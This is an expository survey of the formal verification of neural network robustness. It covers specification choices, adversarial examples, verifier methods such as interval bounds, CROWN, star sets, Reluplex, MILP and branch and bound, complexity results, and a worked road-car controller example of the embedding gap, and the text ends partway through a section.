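# Formal verification of machine learning robustness: specifications, systems under study and tools

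## What a formal robustness claim is made of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have long used it on chip designs, cryptographic code and operating-system kernels. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on data. Much of that work concerns robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof of robustness covers every input in a stated set, which usually has infinitely many members.

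Any proof of robustness involves three choices: the specification, the system under study and the toolchain. The specification states the required behaviour precisely, usually as a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for all of them. The system under study is the software or vehicle to which the specification applies, together with whatever the engineers model of its surroundings. The toolchain covers everything between a requirement in words and a verdict: the specification language, the network's file format, the program that looks for a proof (the verifier) and any program that checks the verifier's answer. The word "verified" means little unless all three are stated. Each choice also limits the others; for example, a specification about crashes can't be checked with a tool that has no model of a car.

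### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights A, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies a simple function f to each resulting number, so it computes f(Ax + b). Each number in the output belongs to one neuron, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Verification work mostly uses the rectified linear unit for f, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the examples. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

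Small networks can compute familiar functions exactly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one with three hidden neurons that returns the larger of two numbers:

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The last two terms together equal x2, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x1 exceeds x2. With inputs 3 and 5, the terms are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. Bollig then keeps the same structure but uses less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. Anyone who tried only those two pairs would say it approximates the same function, but for the inputs −5 and −5 it outputs 0.07 instead of −5.

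That network has nine weights. The networks in the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers, have from about a hundred to 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), too many for anyone to work out what a network does by looking at its weights.

### Why testing leaves gaps

Researchers usually judge a trained network by counting its errors on examples it did not see in training. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how much this test can miss. They took images that a network classified correctly and used ordinary optimisation to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer of their choosing, trading the size of the change against the network's score for that answer. For every image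 they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

One network studied by Szegedy and colleagues read handwritten digits with a test error of 1.64%. Targeted changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. They described the bad inputs as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. A tester who adds random noise and sees no errors has therefore learned little about whether a pocket is there.

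Testing every possible variant is also infeasible. A digit image in that experiment has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel can only stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, a single image has about 10^374 variants.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists many of the attacks, defences and attempted explanations that researchers have since published. Training on adversarial examples is a common defence and helps in part. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) still call the problem unresolved. They add that more data alone will not settle it, because robustness is a statement about inputs that are not in the data set.

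### Robustness as a formula

To prove something about a network, one first has to write down what "correct" means, and for most learned tasks nobody can. Bollig's example is a classifier of animal pictures. A mathematical definition of which pixel patterns show a dog is far out of reach, and anyone who had one would hardly need the network. Robustness avoids the difficulty, because it compares the network only with itself. For a given input x0 and a distance ε, local robustness is the condition

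for all x: if ||x − x0|| ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x0)

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. An input within ε of x0 that gets a different class is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the condition false.

A toy network for car braking, with weights picked by hand, shows how the pieces fit. Its inputs are the gap d to the car ahead, in metres, and the closing speed c, in metres per second. Its output is a braking command in m/s²:

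b = 0.2 · ReLU(30 + 2c − d) − 0.3 · ReLU(10 − d)

The answer counts as "brake hard" when b is at least 3, and as "brake gently or not at all" otherwise. At a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the first ReLU gives 20, the second gives 0, and b is 4, so the answer is "brake hard".

If both sensors can be off by up to 1, the first ReLU lies between 17 and 23, the second stays at 0, and b lies between 3.4 and 4.6. Every such reading leads to hard braking, so the network is locally robust at this point for ε = 1. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. The claim fails for ε = 2. A measured gap of 32 m with a closing speed of 8 m/s is a counterexample, because it gives b = 2.8.

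That calculation used the maximum norm, which lets each input change by up to ε independently. This norm suits separate sensors with separate tolerances, and it is also the common choice for images. The Manhattan norm adds up the sizes of the changes, so with ε = 2 the changes to the two inputs can total at most 2. The worst case then puts the whole change on the closing speed and gives b = 3.2, so the same network is now robust at the same point with the same ε. Using a single ε also makes a change of one metre count as much as a change of one metre per second, so engineers usually rescale the inputs first or give each one its own bound.

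Choosing ε requires a judgement about the world that no verifier can supply. If ε is too small, the proof covers only changes smaller than any real sensor error. If it is too large, the specification is wrong. For example, with ε = 15 the allowed set includes a gap of 45 m to a car that is pulling away, where the answer ought to change.

For image networks, the size of ε also affects how much a verifier can prove. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε at 2/255, meaning that each colour value may change by up to two steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that one network was both correct and robust on 66% of 10,000 test images. For a network of the same design trained for 8/255, the figure was 35%. Part of the drop came from the network rather than the verifier,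 because training for the larger ε also lowered ordinary accuracy from 84% to 57%.

The formula has two limits, whatever numbers are used in it. First, robustness does not imply correctness. A network that mistakes a lorry for open sky still satisfies the formula if it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Second, each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that such neighbourhoods cover the input space only sparsely, and that a deployed network will very likely meet inputs outside all of them.

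### Verdicts, and how far to trust them

A verifier works on one query at a time, which consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. ONNX is the standard file format for the network's layers and weights. VNN-LIB is the standard language for the constraints on inputs and outputs.

By convention, the query describes a counterexample, so the verdicts seem backwards at first. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that a counterexample exists and the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists, which proves the property. The tool returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse to decide. For the braking network, the query would be "find a gap between 29 and 31 and a closing speed between 9 and 11 such that b is below 3", and the right verdict is UNSAT.

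Of the two conclusive verdicts, SAT is easier to check. Anyone can confirm it by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. UNSAT is a claim about all inputs in the set, so its reliability depends on the tool that produced it.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every query correctly. (Boetius and Leue instead define soundness as giving only correct answers, whether the property is true or false, and completeness as always finishing.) Two entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 illustrate the difference. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, first looks for a counterexample and then computes guaranteed limits on the outputs. It answers "unknown" if those limits are too loose to decide the query, so it is incomplete, but its method for proving properties is sound. SobolBox estimates the range of the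 outputs from cleverly chosen sample inputs and reports UNSAT when that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since sampling can miss small pockets of adversarial inputs like those Szegedy et al. described.

Completeness is less useful in practice because a complete verifier can need a very long time to settle a query. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at 2/255, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image and still left 6.6% of the queries unresolved for one network and 14.3% for a wider one. Soundness is also limited in practice because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, verification may treat a network's numbers as exact reals when the running program rounds them.

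### Three specifications for one braking network

Three plausible requirements for the toy braking network are that sensor noise should not change its answer, that it should brake at least as hard when the gap is smaller, and that the car should not hit the one ahead within 5 seconds. Each requirement needs a different model of the system and a different tool.

For sensor noise, the system under study is the network alone, and the input set is a small box around one reading. Any ordinary verifier accepts a query of this form.

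Monotone braking compares two runs of the network. It requires that for every closing speed c and all gaps d′ ≤ d, the command b at (d′, c) is at least the command b at (d, c), so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs. The toy network violates this condition at a closing speed of 10 m/s, where it commands 8 m/s² when the gap is 10 m but only 7.5 m/s² when the gap is 5 m, because the second ReLU switches on below 10 m and subtracts from the command. Each of these inputs still leads to hard braking and is robust to noise of size 1, so a local robustness query around either one would not have revealed the flaw.

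A verifier that handles one network and one input can still check a property that compares two inputs if the comparison is built into a larger network. Boetius and Leue do this by combining two copies of the original network with a component in front that generates pairs of inputs in the right order and another behind that compares the outputs. The first version of VNN-LIB had no way to refer to the same network twice. Version 2.0 adds one, which lets a solver identify both copies as the same network and reuse results about one for the other (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*).

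Noise and monotonicity are both open-loop properties: they concern the network's outputs and nothing that happens afterwards. A collision is something that happens afterwards. The network brakes, the car slows, the gap and closing speed change, and the network sees new inputs that its own output helped to bring about. A property of this whole cycle over time is a closed-loop property, and stating one requires a plant model, the equations for the physical system that the controller acts on. If the car ahead brakes at a steady 2 m/s², a crude plant model for the toy example is

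rate of change of d = −c

rate of change of c = 2 − b

If the cars start 30 m apart with a closing speed of 10 m/s, these equations give a gap that shrinks to about 10.9 m after 3.9 seconds and then grows again. If the closing speed is 20 m/s instead, the cars collide after about 2.4 seconds. At this second starting point, the network commands 8 m/s², and noise of size 1 keeps the command between 7.4 and 8.6. The cars collide even though the network is locally robust there by a wide margin.

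Those two runs each start from one exact point, but a proof has to cover a whole range of starting points at once. This requires a tool that can pass a set of states through the network and the equations of motion in turn. Such tools compute an enclosure of the reachable set, which is a set containing every state the system can get into. If no state in the enclosure is a collision, no collision can happen in the model.

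A more realistic version of the same problem appears in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competition for closed-loop tools, the counterpart to the open-loop VNN-COMP. One of the competition's benchmarks is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead starts 79 to 100 m away and suddenly brakes with a command of −2. The plant model includes air drag and a delay between command and acceleration, and the controller acts every tenth of a second.

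The formal specification requires that the gap between the cars never fall below 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 m at the starting speed. This is stricter than the question as the report puts it, which is whether the cars collide within 5 seconds. One of the four tools, immrax, cannot represent a controller that acts at intervals, so it analyses one that reacts continuously, and its proofs therefore apply to a slightly different system.

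The evidence on the value of such proofs comes from several bodies of work that build on each other. The first is theory, which includes the algorithms inside verifiers and results on the computational difficulty of verification. The next three are the languages that turn a requirement into a query, the yearly competitions, and research on finding errors in the verifiers themselves. Case studies, the largest part, cover learned components in databases and other software, perception and collision-avoidance networks in vehicles, controllers analysed together with their equations of motion, and a camera-guided aircraft that researchers have verified in several different ways. A separate literature deals with networks too large for exact proof. Much of it uses sampling, which gives guarantees that hold only up to a stated probability. The last body of work concerns what aviation and automotive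 authorities will accept.

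## How verification tools reason, and what theory says about the cost

Each neuron in a ReLU network is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. If every neuron keeps the same state for all allowed inputs, the network reduces to one linear formula, whose largest value over a box takes one line of arithmetic to find. Unstable neurons, which are active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others, make verification difficult. Verifiers differ mainly in how they handle these neurons.

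The braking network had no unstable neurons in the box of size 1 around its first test point, which is why a short calculation settled the question there. The next example has two, and it is small enough to try each method by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

z1 = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = x1 − x2, h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = h1 + h2

The claim is that y ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input. It is true, because y never exceeds 2.

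### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. Here z1 and z2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Since the upper limit of 4 is more than 2.5, the method returns "unknown".

The limit of 4 is correct but loose. For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to be 2, but h1 is 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 is 2 only when x2 = −1. Interval arithmetic tracks the range of each number separately and ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same x2. In a deep network, this loss of information builds up from layer to layer. The advantage is speed, since the method takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

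### Linear relaxation and the CROWN family

A tighter method bounds each neuron by a linear formula in place of a constant. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

Together with the lower limits ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, this line encloses a triangle, so it is known as the triangle bound. With l = −2 and u = 2 it becomes ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the bounds for h1 and h2 gives

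y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which they could not do under interval arithmetic, but the bound of 3 is still above 2.5. No other line would help, because the triangle is the tightest convex shape around the graph of a single ReLU, and the point x1 = 1, x2 = 0, h1 = h2 = 1.5 lies inside both triangles.

CROWN, which gave its name to a family of verifiers, applies the same idea to deep networks by working backwards. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron there with one of its bounding lines, collects terms, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. To compute an upper limit, it uses a neuron's upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative.

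For the lower bound, the tool can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because all of these lines stay below ReLU. The choice of α can matter a lot. In the example, α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x1 ≥ −2, α = 0.5 gives y ≥ −1, and α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. Ladner and colleagues describe a variant, α-CROWN, that uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes and optimises the limits on intermediate layers together with those on the output. The method also works for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions, as long as the tool can find a line above and a line below the curve.

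### Zonotopes and star sets

Another family of tools moves a whole set of values forward through the network. One popular shape is the zonotope, which consists of a centre plus a number of line segments, with every point of the form c + e1·g1 + … + em·gm where each e lies between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. For an unstable ReLU, the tool replaces the graph by a slanted band and adds a fresh variable for the position inside the band. With limits of −2 and 2, the band is h = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, so the example becomes

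y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2

This ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit matches the triangle bound. The lower limit is worse than the 0 that plain intervals give, because the band includes negative values that ReLU never produces.

Reading such a range off a zonotope is easy, but deciding whether one zonotope lies inside another is hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the computing time for this problem, and for checking a two-layer ReLU network, must grow steeply with the number of dimensions.

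A star set is more flexible. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where Pα ≤ q

The inequalities Pα ≤ q can tie the coefficients to one another, whereas in a zonotope each coefficient varies independently. An approximate star method can therefore add one variable per unstable neuron and write the three sides of its triangle as constraints. In the example, a linear-programming solver finds that y lies between 0 and 3.

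The exact star method splits the set in two at each unstable neuron. One part gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps h = z, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and h = 0. The example ends with four stars, whose outputs together cover exactly the range from 0 to 2, which proves the claim. The method's weakness is that the number of stars can double at every unstable neuron.

Tumlin and colleagues use the same template for other kinds of input. For a video, c is the original clip and each v is a direction in which the frames may vary. They can also let the network's weights vary, for example to cover the rounding caused by storing them in fewer bits.

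### Exact encodings

A tool can also describe the network's behaviour exactly, rather than enclosing it, and pass the description to a general solver. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, for example, combine a search over logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. The obvious encoding writes each ReLU, with input z and output h, as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0". With n ReLUs, the solver may have to try 2^n combinations of these cases.

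*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It stores the input z and output h of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repeatedly picks a variable that breaks a limit or a ReLU rule and corrects its value.

A search for y ≥ 2.5 in the example could start with x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5. These values satisfy all the linear constraints, but h1 should be 0. Raising z1 to 2 makes it match h1 and forces x1 = x2 = 1. Now z2 is 0, so h2 should be 0, but setting it to 0 lowers y to 2, which is below 2.5. When repairs keep undoing one another like this, the algorithm picks a ReLU and treats its active and inactive cases separately.

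With Reluplex, Katz and colleagues could in practice ignore many ReLUs, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. They proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is the other common encoding. It allows linear constraints plus some variables that must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that for h1 reads

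z1 = h1 − s1, h1 ≥ 0, s1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ 2(1 − a1), s1 ≤ 2a1

with a1 equal to 0 or 1. If a1 = 0, then s1 = 0 and h1 = z1, so the neuron is active. If a1 = 1, then h1 = 0 and the neuron is inactive. The 2s are the limits on z1, which the tool has to compute beforehand. Such limits are only certain to exist if every input has a bounded range.

MILP solvers usually begin by letting a1 take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a1 from the constraints then gives h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2, which is the triangle bound again, so the exact encoding starts from the same relaxation. Tighter limits on z1 make this relaxation tighter. α,β-CROWN uses this on smaller networks by passing the limits from α-CROWN to a MILP solver.

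### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine quickly computed bounds with case splits, a procedure called branch and bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The tool keeps a queue of subproblems and computes a bound for each. If the bound proves the property, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the tool picks an unstable ReLU and adds two subproblems to the queue, one for each sign of its input. The tool has proved the property once the queue is empty.

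On the example, this goes as follows:

- With no split, the triangle bound gives y ≤ 3, so the tool splits on the sign of z1.
- If z1 < 0, then h1 = 0 and y = h2 ≤ 2. This case is finished.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. The triangle bound on h2 gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3, so the tool splits on z2 as well.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0, then y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

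The three finished cases cover every input, and each has a bound of 2, which proves the claim. The tool did not have to split the case z1 < 0 further. On larger networks, stopping early in this way accounts for most of the reduction in work compared with trying all combinations.

A split also adds information about the inputs, and β-CROWN is a fast way to use it. Suppose the tool wants a lower limit on y when z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0. Over the whole box, y = 2·x1 could be as low as −2, but those inputs do not belong to this case. Subtracting non-negative multiples of z1 and z2 can only lower the value for inputs that do belong, so the minimum of

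2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

over the box is a valid lower limit for any β1, β2 ≥ 0. With β1 = β2 = 1 the expression is zero everywhere, which raises the limit from −2 to 0. The tool can tune the βs by gradient steps, just like the slopes α, so it doesn't have to call a linear-programming solver for each case. α,β-CROWN runs these calculations on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that trim the relaxation, and a component called GenBaB handles splits on functions other than ReLU.

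When slopes are optimised, the bound for a subproblem can be worse than the bound for the problem it came from. Ren and colleagues looked for this in the search trees of α,β-CROWN on image classifiers. In four of the five networks, the bound never got worse along at least 97% of the paths from the full problem to a finished case, compared with 72% in the fifth. Because bounds mostly improve with depth, they could split on several ReLUs at once and skip the intermediate steps, which cut average running time by 17% to 30%.

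Tools can also split the input ranges. Cutting the range of x1 at 0 and 0.5 gives three slices. Interval bounds limit y to at most 2 in the first slice, and triangle bounds limit it to at most 1.8 in the second and 2.4 in the third, which also proves the claim. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, but halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d boxes, which is far too many for images.

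### Why the problem is NP-complete

Every exact method above can take exponential time, and complexity theory explains why nobody has found one that doesn't. A problem is in the class NP if each "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where "yes" means that a counterexample exists.

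The statement is right, but Sälzer and Lange found errors in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they did not show that there would be a counterexample with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active. This leaves a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time, and a standard theorem about linear programs guarantees a short solution.

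To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, one translates a known NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

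This is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these values over all m clauses, so the query is whether some input gives an output of m.

There is a catch, since inputs can be fractions. Setting every input to 1/2 always gives the output m, even if no true-or-false assignment works. The network therefore needs an extra output for each variable x,

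ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the query requires all these outputs to be zero. The 2017 proof used a different formula here. Sälzer and Lange show that it let every value between 0 and 1 through, so it excluded nothing. Katz and colleagues had corrected this half in a 2021 journal version, but left the gap about the length of counterexamples.

Bollig notes that if finding a counterexample is NP-complete, then proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Most theorists expect that some true properties have no short proof, so a complete record of the case splits can be enormous. This makes an UNSAT verdict much harder to check than a SAT verdict.

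The problem remains hard even for some simple networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it is NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and also when all weights and biases are limited to three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that it is still NP-complete for networks with at most four neurons per layer, if the networks can be deep.

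### Unstable neurons and input dimension

Without ReLUs, verification is a linear program. Sälzer and Lange point out that with a fixed number of ReLUs it still takes only polynomial time, because a tool can try every combination of active and inactive states. Stable neurons, whose state is already decided, are linear terms, so the exponential part of the running time comes from the number of neurons that remain unstable after the tool has computed its bounds.

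That number depends on the specification as well as the network. In the braking example, both ReLUs are stable around the first test point for small ε, but one becomes unstable once ε exceeds about 6.7. A larger input set usually means more unstable neurons and looser triangles, so the verifier has to settle more cases using weaker bounds.

With k unstable neurons there are 2^k combinations of on and off states, but many of them may be impossible. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight cut through the input space, and these cuts divide the space into regions with one combination each. A first hidden layer of 100 neurons has about 10^30 combinations, but with two inputs at most 5,051 can occur, because 100 straight lines divide a plane into at most that many regions. With five inputs the maximum is about 79 million, and with 100 or more inputs every combination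 can occur.

For a network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows roughly as n^((ℓ−1)d), where d is the number of inputs. A tool could check all the regions one by one. Froese and colleagues prove that no method is fundamentally better, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under this assumption, the number of inputs must appear in the exponent of the running time. The problem is NP-hard even for a constant number of inputs if the number of layers can grow.

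Froese and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even to approximate a network's largest output to within any fixed factor. A fast relaxation such as the triangle bound must therefore be very loose on some networks, unless P = NP.

### Other activations and richer specifications

It is unknown whether a complete verifier can exist for networks with smooth activation functions. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They proved that a complete verifier for these networks exists if and only if some algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. In the 1950s, the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open.

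The link comes from an identity for numbers r between 0 and 1:

ln(r) = σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + ln(1 + r)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. A query can invert a function by fixing its output and solving for its input, so these activations together can express the logarithm. Swapping input and output then gives the exponential function, and multiplication of positive numbers follows because x·y = e^(ln x + ln y).

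Allowing a small error makes the problem much easier. Bournez and colleagues consider a version in which the tool must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if all outputs stay more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even with only six neurons per layer.

The complexity of verifying robustness also depends on the distance function. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) examines this relationship and leaves open whether one of its robustness problems for ReLU networks is coNP-complete.

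For ReLU networks, the search for a counterexample stays in NP when a specification adds "or" and "not" to the linear conditions, or refers to several networks or several runs of one network. The monotone-braking requirement is of this kind. Some properties mix "for all" and "there exists", such as the requirement that every braking command be reachable from some sensor reading. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide all such statements for ReLU networks, as long as the arithmetic is linear. Sälzer and Lange left open how the computational complexity rises with each alternation between "for all" and "there exists".

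Undecidability, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly, arises when the computation has no length limit. Bournez and colleagues feed a network's output back in as its next input and ask whether the output ever reaches a given region, a question that matters for closed-loop properties. The problem is NP-complete if the number of steps counts in full towards its size. If the step limit is written in binary, so that twenty digits are enough for a million steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, and NEXP provably contains harder problems than NP. With no step limit, the problem is undecidable.

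The proof builds a network of width four that simulates any given computer program. It stores the program's memory in the digits of real numbers, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between those digits lets a continuous function read the first digit reliably. Most real numbers do not encode a valid memory, so one neuron sets a permanent flag as soon as the computation reaches a digit other than 1 or 3.

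Networks that read sequences face the same barrier. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether there is an input text that the network accepts. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove the same for an idealised class of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, though it is still NP-complete or NEXP-complete, depending on how the limit is written. The problem is also decidable if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do, but it is still NEXP-hard.

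### Worst cases and real networks

All these hardness results concern the worst network of a given size. The networks in the proofs have weights that encode a logic puzzle or a computer program, and training on data has no particular tendency to produce such weights. Worst-case hardness can matter little in practice. For example, people train useful networks every day, even though training is also hard in the worst case. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), deciding whether any weights bring a network's error below a threshold is complete for a class at least as hard as NP, even with two inputs and two outputs.

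Verification tools can also succeed after examining far fewer cases than the theoretical count. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula for the number of regions gives about 10^51. Reluplex still proved properties of these networks. Ren and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN's search trees for their image classifiers had 163 to 2,535 subproblems, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

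The theory also cannot predict which practical queries will be easy. Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how many neurons stay unstable and how loose the bounds are, and at present one has to run a verifier to find out. Even a problem that is decidable, or solvable in polynomial time for a fixed input dimension, can take centuries to solve.

The table compares the main families. The sizes are examples from Katz, Ladner, Ren, Tumlin and their colleagues. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic and a bug-free tool.

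| Family | Layers | Specifications | Guarantee | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Almost any | Input boxes, linear output conditions | Sound, incomplete | Any network that the computer can run, but bounds loosen with depth |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN, α-CROWN) | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU and smooth activations | Input boxes, linear output conditions | Sound, incomplete | Image networks with thousands of inputs |
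| Zonotopes and star sets (CORA, NNV3) | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | VNN-LIB queries; in NNV3 also fairness and changes to weights | Sound; exact stars are also complete for ReLU networks | Digit classifier with 784 inputs and about 2,300 hidden neurons, for small changes to one layer's weights |
| SMT (Reluplex, Marabou) | Mainly ReLU and other piecewise-linear layers | Logical combinations of linear conditions | Sound and complete | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs |
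| MILP | Piecewise-linear layers | Linear conditions with "and" and "or", bounded inputs | Sound and complete | Smaller networks |
| Branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | As for linear relaxation | VNN-LIB queries | Sound; complete for ReLU networks, given enough time | Commonly 784 to 3,072 inputs; competition entries on networks of up to 138 million parameters, not all solved |

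## Turning a requirement into a question a tool can answer

Every method in the previous section needs a query about numbers, so someone must first translate an engineer's requirement, such as "the car stays on the road", into that form. A verifier cannot detect a mistake in this translation.

### The embedding gap

A network usually runs as part of a larger program. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a typical program of this kind as ordinary code, s, that relies on a learned component. The component turns a real-world object into a vector (the embedding, e), runs the network f on it, and turns the result back into something meaningful (the unembedding, u). Rescaling metres to numbers between 0 and 1 and resizing a photograph are both embeddings. For sentences, the embedding is usually itself a language model.

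A proof about the whole program then needs three lemmas:

- The network f has property Ξ, which is a condition on vectors.
- Any network with property Ξ, once wrapped in e and u, has property Φ, which is a condition in real-world units.
- Any component with property Φ gives the whole program property Ψ, the original requirement.

A verifier can prove the lemma about Ξ. The step from Φ to Ψ suits an interactive theorem prover, a program in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks every step. The lemma in between suits neither tool, which leaves a hole in the proof called the embedding gap. Verifiers cannot handle arbitrary code in e and u, and in a theorem prover the user would have to write out conditions on what may be thousands of unlabelled numbers.

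Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, work through a small case. A car drives along a straight road 6 m wide in a changing crosswind. At each time step, its controller receives the current sensor reading r and the previous reading q, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. The condition Φ on the controller is

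if |r| ≤ 3.25 and |q| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2r − q| < 1.25

A little algebra on their model shows where the 1.25 comes from. The car's next position equals

(c + 2r − q) + wind shift − 2 · (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error)

The first term is below 1.25 in magnitude, and the others are at most 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so their sum is below 3 in magnitude, which is half the width of the road. A car that has been on the road for two steps therefore stays on it at the next step and, by induction, at every later step.

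The embedding rescales each reading r, in metres, to (r + 4)/8 before the network receives it, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. In terms of the rescaled readings x0 and x1, the negation of Φ splits into two queries, one for each side of the absolute value. Both restrict x0 and x1 to the rescaled range. One adds the condition c + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25, and the other adds c + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≤ 2.75. If both are UNSAT, the controller has property Φ. An expert on cars could check Φ by reading it, but would be unlikely to notice an error in the queries, such as 5.75 in place of 5.25.

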